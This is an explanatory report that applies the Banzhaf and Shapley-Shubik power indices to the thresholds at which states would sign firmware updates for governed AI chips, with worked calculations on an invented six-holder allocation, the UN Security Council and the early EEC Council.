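# Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik Power Indices Applied to Signing Thresholds for AI Chip Keys

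## What would states sign, and how does a threshold turn signatures into a decision?

The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure voting power by how often each member's vote would decide the result. They apply to bodies whose members cast different numbers of votes, such as shareholders' meetings or the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund. A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51. Any two can pass it and none can pass it alone, so the shareholder with 2 votes has the same power as each of the others.

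Votes of this kind also appear in some proposals for governing AI internationally. The most advanced AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips, which makes the chips a convenient place to enforce an agreement between states. Under these proposals, each chip has a mechanism that enforces a set of rules, and the rules change only when enough states digitally sign the change. "Enough" might mean all the states, a majority of them, or states that together hold a required number of votes. A state's power can vary greatly depending on which of these rules is used.

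### Why control of the keys is control of the rules

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components. Many devices have secure boot, which lets them run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

Signing uses a pair of keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and builds the matching public key into the device. To release an update, the manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware, a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs that hash with the private key. The device recomputes the hash from the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Only someone with the private key can make a matching signature, so the public key doesn't need to be secret. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the public keys into the chip's wiring, where nobody can misconfigure them after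 manufacture.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a governance mechanism built on this check, called flexHEG for short. It places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and has access to the data and instructions that pass in and out. Its firmware can contain a ruleset, which might limit the computation used to train one model or require a standard evaluation during large training runs. The guarantee processor can block any workload that breaks the ruleset.

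The chip's current firmware sets its rules, and the owners of the accepted keys decide what that firmware is by signing it. Petrie and colleagues leave open who those owners should be. It could be the chip's owner alone, or a quorum of states.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an update can change both the rules a chip enforces and how it accepts later updates, including which parties may sign and how many signatures they need. Unless the firmware sets a higher threshold for changes to the signing process, a group of states large enough to pass an ordinary update can also rewrite the voting rule and remove the other states from it.

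All of this depends on the signature check being hard to bypass, and physical attacks on it exist. In the most common one, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, an attacker replaces the firmware and applies a jolt of voltage at the exact moment of the check so that it wrongly passes. The enclosure is meant to prevent this. An analysis of voting power has to assume the hardware is secure, because a state that can run unsigned firmware doesn't need to win votes.

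### Approvers, expiry dates and extensions

An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the fullest account of who might sign. Its basic configuration has a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states, whose public keys are put into the guarantee processor at assembly. Every approver must sign any change to the rules.

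Each update also specifies how long it remains valid. They give three months as an example but suggest that the first versions might last only one month so that bugs get fixed quickly. If an update expires before the owner installs a newer one, the device locks down. Without an expiry date, an owner could avoid a new rule by not installing the update that contains it.

Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which chips need a fresh licence at intervals, and each licence names the oldest firmware version that may still run. In Petrie's design, thousands of small circuits across the chip each keep a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. A circuit stops doing its part of the chip's work when its allowance is at zero. Petrie treats who grants the licences as outside the paper's scope, but he recommends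 a quorum of key owners so that a thief would have to steal several keys instead of one.

If approval must be unanimous, a single approver can stop every chip in the system by refusing to sign the next version before the current one expires. An approver could threaten this to extract concessions from the rest. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly found a way around the mechanism on its own chips, because it could refuse all signatures and shut down only everyone else's chips.

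The proposed remedy is to let a smaller group extend the life of the current firmware without changing its rules. Such a renewal might need a majority of approvers or, in the simplest case, only one. A renewal therefore has its own threshold, and the states that can block it may differ from those that can block a rule change.

A low threshold for renewals creates a different problem. Suppose all approvers sign a stricter version after new evidence of some danger, but one of them also quietly signs an extension of the old version and keeps using it in a few of its data centres. The chips there have a valid signature but no information that a newer version exists. Chips could report their firmware version remotely, with a safeguard against reverting to an earlier one, but an owner could claim that some chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private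 key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, which would make conflicting signatures impossible; they leave the details to further research. The problem also matters for the voting analysis, because voting theory usually assumes one motion with one result, whereas a signing key can approve two incompatible results.

Aarne and Petrie favor unanimity mainly because it protects against abuse. If any approver can block a change, a rule passes only when there is real international agreement about the risk, and no group can use the mechanism to push its own politics. They also acknowledge drawbacks. The most risk-tolerant approver effectively sets the level of caution for everyone, and a larger set of approvers will usually include a more risk-tolerant one. Agreement also takes longer with more approvers, while the technology moves fast. Smaller states may see little reason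 to join a system run by large ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest giving a bloc of smaller states one collective seat as an approver.

### Votes in place of approvers

The main alternative is a vote in which an update needs *k* of *n* total votes, and different states can have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie think even some large multinational companies might have the leverage to negotiate a vote. They also consider splitting one state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect states would make their representatives vote together. If that is right, treating each state as a single weighted voter loses little.

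They doubt that major states would accept a vote they could lose. States with a controlling share of votes could write a ruleset that slows down one type of chip or model in order to harm the state that uses it most. Their motive might be a political quarrel or a wish to force a leading developer to share its technology. No clear mechanism could guarantee neutral rules. Major states would therefore each insist on enough votes to block new rules alone, which would in effect make them approvers.

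(The paper puts the number of votes needed for this at *n − k*. The exact figure is one more. A state with *n − k* votes leaves the others with *k*, and *k* is enough to pass the update.)

This is an argument from incentives, and no negotiation has yet tested it. Aarne and Petrie note that it might fail because some states could welcome a supermajority's power over any single state as a check on the concentration of power, and could agree to it if they were unsure whether it would ever be used against them. Losing a vote would also be more bearable if chips with expired firmware reverted to a restrictive baseline ruleset that still allowed ordinary uses, because an outvoted state would then lose less by refusing the new rules. But such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and a major state would probably still not accept being permanently shut out of frontier AI research.

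If the prediction holds, the choice between approvers and votes makes little difference to the largest states, which get a veto either way, but a great deal of difference to everyone else. Under unanimity, the smallest approver has the same blocking power as the largest. In a weighted vote, a middle-sized state could change the outcome often, rarely or never, depending on the threshold as well as its number of votes.

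### An invented allocation of votes

By early December 2026, the mechanisms closest to adoption were those that locate chips. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, US lawmakers were negotiating that act as part of the annual defence bill, and it would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require the newer cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The one flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mentioned in April 2025 works by measuring a chip's power consumption.

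None of these involves several states signing firmware together, so there is no real allocation of votes to study. A renewed search in December 2026 found no published study that computes power indices for AI chip keys. The closest match was *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which applies the Banzhaf index to the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund.

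An invented allocation will have to do. Call it the six-holder example:

| Holder | Weight |
|---|---|
| United States | 30 |
| China | 25 |
| European Union | 20 |
| Japan | 12 |
| South Korea | 8 |
| Joint seat for other states | 5 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has proposed them, and they don't forecast what the six would agree on. They add up to 100, so each weight is also a percentage, and they are uneven enough for small shifts in the threshold to matter. All calculations based on them are original to this report and don't come from published results. The joint seat follows the suggestion of a collective approver for smaller states. Taiwan is not on the list, and its place among the holders would be disputed. It manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, which gives it a strong claim to a key, but China regards Taiwan as part of its own territory and would probably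 object to it having a separate one.

Voting theory has standard terms for such a rule. In *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) the set-up is a group of players, each with a whole-number weight, and a quota *q*. Each player votes for or against. The players who vote for the decision form a coalition *S*, and *S* wins if its total weight *w(S)* is at least *q*. Put in terms of chip keys:

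| Term | Meaning | In the six-holder example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A state, or a group of states acting as one, that holds a key for signing chip firmware | The European Union is one holder, whatever its members think individually |
| Weight | The number of votes that a holder's signature carries | Japan's weight is 12 |
| Threshold | The total weight of signatures that chips need before they accept an update; voting theory calls it the quota | The six might settle on 67 |
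| Coalition | Any set of holders who sign the same update; it is winning if it meets the rule and losing if it does not | At 67, the United States, China and Japan win with exactly 67; with South Korea in Japan's place they lose with 63 |
| Pivotal | Said of a holder whose signature turns a losing coalition into a winning one | At 67, Japan is pivotal when it joins the United States and China, who have 55 without it |
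| Veto | The ability of one holder to stop any update by refusing to sign | At 71 the United States has a veto, because the other five have only 70 |
| Powerless holder | A holder that is never pivotal, whatever its weight; voting theory calls it a dummy | At 95 the joint seat is powerless: the other five must all sign, and once they have, they already have 95 |

Whether a state is pivotal depends on who else has signed. In a coalition of the United States, China and Japan, all three are pivotal, since the update fails if any one of them drops out. Japan's 12 votes therefore matter as much in that coalition as the United States' 30. If the European Union also signs, Japan is no longer pivotal, because the other three have 75 votes, enough to pass the update without it.

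### A missing signature is a no

Many voting bodies let a member abstain. In the UN Security Council a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass without endorsing it. A signing threshold has no room for this. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the check on the chip, and it is short. The program goes through the signatures that came with the update, skips any from a signer who is not on the authorised list, skips second signatures from the same signer, and tests the rest against the stored public keys. As soon as the number of valid signers reaches *k*, the update passes. If the list runs out first, it fails. (This version counts every signer once; giving signers different weights takes a further step in the design.)

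The procedure counts signatures but does not record refusals. A holder that opposes the update, one whose government is undecided and one that has lost its key all add nothing to the total. The standard indices suit this procedure well because they also give each voter only two choices. States therefore cannot stay neutral in practice. If a government withholds its signature to keep out of a quarrel between two others, it helps whichever one wants the update to fail.

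A holder can easily prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving it did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key.

In most voting bodies, a failed motion leaves the current rules in place. But when chip firmware has an expiry date and neither an update nor a renewal passes, the current rules lapse and the chips lock down or fall back to a baseline. A holder that wants to keep the current rules therefore has to sign for them again every few months and find enough others who will do the same.

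## How do the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices measure power?

Both indices measure how often a holder is pivotal. The Banzhaf index counts the combinations of other holders that would fall short of the threshold without this holder's signature but meet it with that signature. The Shapley-Shubik index considers every order in which the holders could sign one after another, and counts the orders in which this holder's signature brings the total up to the threshold.

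### The two formulas

Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, gives the formulas side by side, and they are almost the same. For a holder *i*:

Absolute Banzhaf index: B(i) = Σ (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Shapley-Shubik index: φ(i) = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of holders, and *S* is any set of holders that leaves out *i*. The sign Σ means we add up the terms for all such sets, including the empty set. The value *v(S)* is 1 if *S* is a winning coalition and 0 if it is a losing one, and *S ∪ {i}* is *S* with *i* added. The term in square brackets is therefore 1 when *i* is pivotal and 0 otherwise.

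The two formulas differ only in the factor in front of the bracket, which is the same for every set in the Banzhaf formula. The other *n* − 1 holders can sign or refuse in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and B(i) is the fraction of these ways in which *i* is pivotal. This is also the probability that *i* is pivotal if each of the others decides by tossing a fair coin. Dividing B(i) by the sum of all holders' indices gives the Banzhaf share.

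In the Shapley-Shubik formula, *s* is the number of holders in *S*, and an exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and 0! is defined as 1). The members of *S* can sign before *i* in *s*! different orders, and the remaining holders can follow in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. There are *n*! orders in total, so the factor is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. Each order has one pivotal holder, so the Shapley-Shubik values add up to 1.

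### The six-holder example at 67

With six holders there are 2⁶ = 64 possible coalitions. At a threshold of 67, the following 17 win:

| Who signs | Total weight | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| US, China, EU | 75 | All three |
| US, China, Japan | 67 | All three |
| US, China, South Korea, joint seat | 68 | All four |
| US, EU, Japan, South Korea | 70 | All four |
| US, EU, Japan, joint seat | 67 | All four |
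| US, China, EU, Japan | 87 | US, China |
| US, China, EU, South Korea | 83 | US, China, EU |
| US, China, EU, joint seat | 80 | US, China, EU |
| US, China, Japan, South Korea | 75 | US, China, Japan |
| US, China, Japan, joint seat | 72 | US, China, Japan |
| Everyone except the US | 70 | All five |
| Everyone except China | 75 | US, EU, Japan |
| Everyone except the EU | 80 | US, China |
| Everyone except Japan | 88 | US, China |
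| Everyone except South Korea | 92 | US |
| Everyone except the joint seat | 95 | US |
| All six | 100 | Nobody |

In six of these coalitions, every member is pivotal. These six are the minimal winning coalitions, and each of the others is a minimal winning coalition with extra signers.

In the last column, the United States is pivotal 15 times, China 11, the European Union and Japan 7 each, and South Korea and the joint seat 3 each. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) gives a shortcut that can check these counts: twice the number of winning coalitions that contain a holder, minus the total number of winning coalitions. The United States is in 16 of the 17, and 2 × 16 − 17 = 15. Japan is in 12, and 2 × 12 − 17 = 7.

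We divide each count by 2⁵ = 32 to get the absolute Banzhaf index, and by 46, the sum of the counts, to get the Banzhaf share.

The Shapley-Shubik index also takes the size of the coalition into account. Japan completes the coalition of the United States, China and Japan if the first two sign before it, in either order, and the other three holders sign after it, in any of 6 orders. This happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders, or 1/60. Completing a coalition of four is also worth 1/60, and completing one of five is worth 2/60. The United States is pivotal in ten coalitions of three or four and in five coalitions of five, so its index is 10/60 + 10/60 = 20/60.

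| Holder | Weight | Times pivotal | Absolute Banzhaf index | Banzhaf share | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 15 | 15/32 = 46.9% | 32.6% | 20/60 = 33.3% |
| China | 25 | 11 | 11/32 = 34.4% | 23.9% | 14/60 = 23.3% |
| European Union | 20 | 7 | 7/32 = 21.9% | 15.2% | 9/60 = 15.0% |
| Japan | 12 | 7 | 7/32 = 21.9% | 15.2% | 9/60 = 15.0% |
| South Korea | 8 | 3 | 3/32 = 9.4% | 6.5% | 4/60 = 6.7% |
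| Joint seat | 5 | 3 | 3/32 = 9.4% | 6.5% | 4/60 = 6.7% |

The European Union has 20 votes and Japan has 12, yet they have equal power on both indices. The extra 8 votes would matter only if some combination of the other four holders had between 47 and 54 votes, because the European Union could then complete the coalition and Japan could not. No combination of the United States, China, South Korea and the joint seat has a total in that range. The closest totals are 43 and 55. For a similar reason, South Korea has no more power than the joint seat, despite its 3 extra votes.

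Napel (2017) points out in *Voting Power* that many different lists of weights can describe the same rule. Here we could replace the six weights with 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and the threshold with 9, and the same 17 coalitions would win. A negotiator who saw only the original numbers might fight hard for the European Union to have 20 votes and Japan 12, without noticing that swapping the two numbers would not change which coalitions win.

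### Where the indices came from

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the Banzhaf index to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist who was interested in how a world assembly such as the new United Nations should distribute votes. Penrose reasoned that a more powerful voter should be on the winning side more often. But if everyone votes at random, even a voter with no power agrees with the result half the time. He therefore measured power by how far the chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half, and observed that this excess is half the probability of being pivotal. In 1952 he doubled the measure, which made it equal to what is now called the absolute Banzhaf index.

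In the six-holder example, South Korea would agree with the result in 35 of the 64 cases, or 55%. A holder with no power would agree in 32, so nearly all of South Korea's success is luck.

Penrose's work went largely unnoticed. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which applied Shapley's earlier work in game theory to voting. That work had assigned a value to each player in a game where players can team up and divide what they win. Shapley and Shubik also asserted that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover reject this because the proof behind it covers cooperative games in general and doesn't carry over to the narrower class of games that represent voting rules.

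John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented Penrose's approach in 1965 while criticising weighted voting in US legislatures. He cared about the ratio of one legislator's power to another's, and his followers later divided each legislator's power by the total to get shares. The sociologist James Coleman, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work, arrived at related measures in a 1971 chapter that has the same title as Coleman (1968), *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*.

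The habit of using shares caused a lasting error. Suppose three voters must all agree and a fourth has no vote. Each of the three has an absolute Banzhaf index of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. If the fourth also gets a vote, and any three of the four can pass a motion, each original voter's absolute index rises to 3/8 but its share falls to 1/4. The shares alone suggest that the original voters lost power, although each is now pivotal more often. Comparing thresholds therefore requires the absolute index.

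### Influence over the outcome or a share of a prize

In the 1990s Felsenthal and Machover, with the mathematician William Zwicker, separated two ideas of voting power that most earlier writers had not distinguished. According to *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003), the first is influence over whether a proposal passes, and the second is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. In the first case, voters want particular policies, each votes according to its view of the proposal, and the result affects everyone, including those who voted against it. In the second, voters mainly want to be on the winning side and to get as much as possible for joining it. A party that bargains for cabinet posts in return for its support is close to the second case.

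They argue that the absolute Banzhaf index measures influence and that the Shapley-Shubik index, if it measures anything, measures a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Coleman had already objected that this prize model fits few real bodies, because the usual question is whether to take an action whose consequences the winners can't divide as they like.

Chip rules look like a question of influence, because the signers have no fixed sum to divide. If an update limits the computation that anyone may use to train a model, the limit applies to the chips of every holder, whether or not it signed. On this view the Banzhaf index is the better choice, and it also allows comparisons between thresholds.

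This is open to dispute, because holders could also bargain over their signatures. Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could withhold its signature to extract concessions, such as access to technology or an exemption in the ruleset, which would be something like a prize. The prize model also requires holders to make binding deals and check that the others keep them, which makes it unsuitable for secret ballots, but digital signatures are easy to check. I still expect most of what is at stake in an update to be the rule itself, but there would be a stronger case for using the Shapley-Shubik index if negotiations over chip firmware came to resemble coalition talks.

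### Coin tosses and shared opinions

The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that both indices can also be read as the probability that a voter is pivotal, under different assumptions about how voters decide. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) summarizes his two models. In the independent model, each voter's probability of supporting a proposal is drawn separately at random between 0 and 1. These probabilities average one half, so the result is the same as if each voter tossed a coin, and the chance of being pivotal is the absolute Banzhaf index. In the other model, all voters share a single probability, drawn anew for each proposal, so some proposals appeal to almost everyone and others to almost no one. The chance of being pivotal is then the Shapley-Shubik index.

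South Korea shows how this works. At 67 it is pivotal in three situations:

- The United States, China and the joint seat have signed, and the European Union and Japan have not.
- The United States, the European Union and Japan have signed, and China and the joint seat have not.
- Everyone else except the United States has signed.

If each of the others signs with probability *p*, the first two situations each have probability p³(1 − p)², and the third has probability p⁴(1 − p). South Korea's chance of being pivotal is the sum, 2p³(1 − p)² + p⁴(1 − p). This chance is 3/32 at p = 1/2, which is South Korea's absolute Banzhaf index. Its average over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 is 4/60, which is South Korea's Shapley-Shubik index.

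The choice of index partly depends on whether the holders' opinions move together. Petróczy and Csató use the Shapley-Shubik index for the EU Council because they think support from some countries makes support from others more likely. The same could be true for chips, since new evidence that some kind of training run is dangerous would probably make every government more willing to restrict it. Felsenthal and Machover object that voters with a shared *p* behave like identical clones, which is a substantial assumption for a measure meant to describe the voting rule alone. Neither model describes two rivals who tend to take opposite sides, which matters for an allocation in which the United States and China have the most votes.

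With many voters, coin tossing nearly always produces "yes" votes worth about half the total, so hardly anyone is ever pivotal at a threshold of two thirds or three quarters. To correct this, *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each voter say yes with a probability equal to the threshold. In the six-holder example, where p = 0.67, the United States would be pivotal 63% of the time, up from 47%, and Japan 28%, up from 22%. But the shares hardly change: 33% for the United States, 23% for China, 15% each for the European Union and Japan, and 7% each for the last two holders. With six holders and this threshold, the shares don't depend much on which of these models we use.

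The story about orders of signing has also drawn criticism. Haimanko notes that voting may be secret or simultaneous, that some voters may never be persuaded, and that voters who can see the count have a reason to time their votes to be pivotal. That last point would apply to chip keys if holders could see which signatures had come in, because a government might wait until only one more signature was needed. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the Shapley-Shubik index never depended on this story, since its justification comes from Shapley's general theory.

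Haimanko offers a different defence, which suits signing keys rather well. If no holder has a veto, a holder's Shapley-Shubik value equals its average value across the versions of the rule in which one holder has dropped out. Suppose one of the six holders, each equally likely, loses its key and the threshold stays at 67. If the United States drops out, the remaining five must all sign, and South Korea's value is 1/5. South Korea's value is 1/20 if any of the other four drops out, and 0 if South Korea itself does. The average is 4/60, the same as its value when all six keys work. The Banzhaf index does not have this property. The property is a reason to take the Shapley-Shubik index seriously as a measure of influence, although I doubt it settles the matter.

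### The power to pass and the power to block

Both indices give a holder the same score for its power to pass an update as for its power to block one. In the coalition of the United States, China and Japan, Japan's signature raises the total from 55 to 67 and the update passes. If Japan refuses instead, it joins the European Union, South Korea and the joint seat, which raises the votes withheld from 33, one too few to block the update, to 45. Whenever a holder's signature makes an update pass, its refusal would make the update fail, so the Banzhaf count is the same for both. For Shapley-Shubik, reversing an order of signing gives an order of refusing with the same pivotal holder.

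When the threshold is 67, it takes 34 votes to block an update. Lowering the threshold to 34 would leave every holder's Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik values unchanged, but 47 of the 64 coalitions would win instead of 17. The rule's decisiveness, which is the proportion of coalitions that win, would rise from 27% to 73%. Coleman called this proportion the power of a collectivity to act. A state that fears having rules imposed on it would see the two thresholds as very different systems.

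Coleman's other two measures separate the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. A holder's power to prevent action is the probability that it is pivotal given that the update passes, and its power to initiate action is the same probability given that the update fails. Both measures use the Banzhaf index's count of pivotal cases, divided by the 17 winning coalitions for preventing and by the 47 losing ones for initiating.

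| Holder | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15/17 = 88% | 15/47 = 32% |
| China | 11/17 = 65% | 11/47 = 23% |
| European Union, Japan (each) | 7/17 = 41% | 7/47 = 15% |
| South Korea, joint seat (each) | 3/17 = 18% | 3/47 = 6% |

At a threshold of 67, the United States could have stopped most of the updates that passed, but could have rescued less than a third of those that failed. A holder with a veto would have a power to prevent of 100%, because no update could pass without its approval.

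Życzkowski and Słomczyński note that under any single rule, the power to prevent and the power to initiate are both proportional to the Banzhaf index. Here every holder has about 2.8 times as much power to prevent as to initiate. The two measures therefore add nothing to a ranking of the holders, but they are useful for comparing thresholds. At a threshold of 34, the two columns would swap. For chip keys, the comparison depends on what a failed vote does, because blocking a renewal would let the current firmware expire instead of keeping it in place.

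### How far apart the indices can be

In the six-holder example, the Banzhaf share and the Shapley-Shubik index differ by at most one percentage point. *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council* (Herne and Nurmi, 1993) also found only small differences between the indices in the European Community's Council of Ministers for thresholds between a simple majority and about 70%, but clear differences at very high thresholds.

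The UN Security Council, with five permanent members and ten elected ones, is a more dramatic case. Abe (2026) reports in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* that a permanent member has about 100 times the power of an elected member by the Shapley-Shubik index and about 10 times by the Banzhaf index. Both figures assume that a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones. This rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each elected member has 1, and a resolution needs at least 39 to pass.

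We get the Banzhaf ratio by counting the cases in which each kind of member is pivotal. A permanent member is pivotal when the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of elected members, 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 contain fewer than four, which leaves 848. An elected member is pivotal only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. Three members can be chosen from nine in 84 ways. The ratio is 848 to 84, or about 10 to 1.

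Under Shapley-Shubik, an elected member is pivotal only if it votes ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. Its chance of voting ninth is 1/15. The eight members before it could be any of 3,003 combinations of the other fourteen, and the same 84 of these include all five permanent members. Its index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003 = 4/2,145, or about 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 40/2,145. The permanent members share the rest equally, so each has 421/2,145, or about 19.6%, which is about 105 times an elected member's index.

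The gap comes mostly from the largest coalitions. When the other fourteen members have all voted yes, a permanent member is still pivotal. This is one of the permanent member's 848 cases in the Banzhaf count, but it contributes 1/15 to the Shapley-Shubik index, about a third of the member's total, because a given member comes last in one of every fifteen orders. Straffin's models lead to the same explanation, since coin tossing gives very little weight to popular resolutions. If each member supports a resolution with probability 0.9, a permanent member is pivotal about 66% of the time, while an elected member almost never is, because there are nearly always more than enough elected votes.

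Abe points out that critics of a voting rule can choose the index that makes power look concentrated, while its supporters can choose the one that makes it look dispersed. The same dispute would arise over any agreement on chip keys that gave several large states a veto, so it would be wise to report both indices and state the assumptions behind each.

This model treats a permanent member's abstention as a veto, as nearly all the literature does. Felsenthal and Machover complain that this misstates the Council's rule.

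Neither ratio shows how rarely such a rule would let anything pass. Only 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions win, a decisiveness of 2.6%. The original Council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including all five permanent ones, so 57 of 2,048 coalitions won, or 2.8%. Coleman concluded in 1968 that the rules had nearly immobilised the Council from the start and that enlarging it had made the problem slightly worse.

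## When does a share of votes hide a veto or leave a holder powerless?

The UN Charter names the five states whose agreement a Security Council resolution needs. In a weighted vote, the weights and the threshold can give a state the same veto without naming it. They can also leave another holder with votes that never affect the outcome. Both are hard to see in a list of weights, but simple tests can reveal them.

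### Tests for a veto, sole control and powerlessness

Let *W* be the total weight of all holders, *w* the weight of the holder we are testing and *q* the threshold.

A holder has a veto if the votes of all the other holders, *W − w*, add up to less than *q*. With whole-number weights, a veto takes at least *W − q* + 1 votes. The same test works for a group of holders that refuse together, with their combined weight as *w*.

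A holder decides alone if it can pass an update that everyone else opposes and stop one that everyone else wants. The first requires *w* ≥ *q* and the second requires *W − w* < *q*. If the threshold is more than half of the total, a holder that meets the first condition always meets the second, because the others have less than half. With a lower threshold, it may not. If a renewal needed only 5 votes in the six-holder example, each of the six could renew the firmware alone, but none could stop the others from doing so.

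A holder is pivotal when the others who sign have fewer than *q* votes but at least *q − w*. It is powerless if no combination of the other holders has a total in that range. This test takes more work than the other two because it requires checking every combination of the others (32 in the six-holder example). The range is *w* votes wide, so the totals can more easily all fall outside it when the holder has few votes.

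If one holder decides alone, all the others are powerless. Every coalition that includes the deciding holder wins and every coalition without it loses, so no other signature changes the result. Voting theory calls the deciding holder a dictator and the others dummies.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński give an example in which a party gains seats and loses all its power. A parliament has four parties with 42, 24, 20 and 14 seats, and decides by simple majority. The largest party can pass a bill with any one of the others, and the other three can pass one together, so the Banzhaf shares are 50% for the largest party and 16.7% for each of the rest. Then the party with 24 seats breaks up, with half of its members joining the largest party and the rest splitting evenly between the other two. This leaves parties with 54, 26 and 20 seats. The party that had 20 seats now has 26, but it is powerless because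 the largest party has a majority.

### The difference one vote can make

China has 25 of the 100 votes in the six-holder example. If an update needs 75, the other five can pass it without China, since they have exactly 75. If it needs 76, they can't, so China has a veto. In a treaty, this could be the difference between "at least three quarters" and "more than three quarters".

At the threshold of 75, Aarne and Petrie's figure of *n − k* votes for a veto would be 25, one too few.

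Three coalitions have exactly 75 votes, and all three lose when the threshold rises to 76: everyone except China; the United States, China and the European Union; and the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. The change affects China as follows:

| | Threshold 75 | Threshold 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalitions, out of 64 | 11 | 8 |
| Times China is pivotal | 9 | 8 |
| China's absolute Banzhaf index | 28.1% | 25.0% |
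| China's Banzhaf share | 26.5% | 28.6% |
| China's power to prevent | 82% | 100% |

The higher threshold gives China a veto but lowers its absolute Banzhaf index, because updates are harder to pass and China's signature is enough to pass one in fewer cases. Someone who looked only at that index would conclude that China had lost power. Coleman's power to prevent rises to 100%, which shows the veto.

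The change also gives China as much power as the United States. At 75, only the United States has a veto, and it is pivotal 11 times to China's 9. At 76, both have vetoes. Holders with vetoes have equal power whatever their weights, so each is pivotal 8 times even though the United States has 5 more votes.

### Luxembourg, 1958–1972

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began with six members. In its Council of Ministers, Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Germany had about two hundred times as many people as Luxembourg but only four times as many votes, so Luxembourg seemed heavily overrepresented.

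Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. To be pivotal, it needed the other states in favour to have exactly 11 votes, one short of the 12 required. But the other five states each had an even number of votes, so no combination of them could add up to 11.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński give the full count, in which 14 of the 64 coalitions win:

| State | Votes | Winning coalitions with it | Winning coalitions without it | Times pivotal | Absolute Banzhaf index | Banzhaf share |
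|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 31.3% | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The 14 winning coalitions form seven pairs that differ only in whether Luxembourg is a member. Each coalition contains either all three large states or two of them plus Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's Shapley-Shubik index is also zero, because a holder that is never pivotal in a coalition can't be pivotal in any order of signing.

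Raising or lowering the threshold by one vote would have given Luxembourg as much power as Belgium or the Netherlands, which each had twice its votes. At 13, Luxembourg would have been pivotal in the four cases where the others in favour had exactly 12 votes, and Belgium and the Netherlands would also have been pivotal four times each. At 11, all three would have been pivotal six times each.

The 12-vote rule applied to proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other decisions, the Treaty of Rome also required at least four states in favour. Luxembourg did have some power over those decisions, because it could join the three large states as the required fourth.

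When the United Kingdom, Ireland and Denmark joined, Luxembourg received a second vote and was no longer powerless. After Greece joined, Luxembourg had the same voting power as Denmark and Ireland, even though it had 2 votes and they had 3 each. Each change in membership and weights altered the relation between votes and power. Later EU rules need a computer to analyse because they involve many more members and more than one test.

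Chip negotiators could repeat the mistake by choosing round numbers. If every large holder has a multiple of 5 votes and the threshold is 70 or 75, a joint seat with 4 votes or fewer would be powerless, for the same reason Luxembourg was. In the six-holder example, the weights of 12 and 8 help avoid this.

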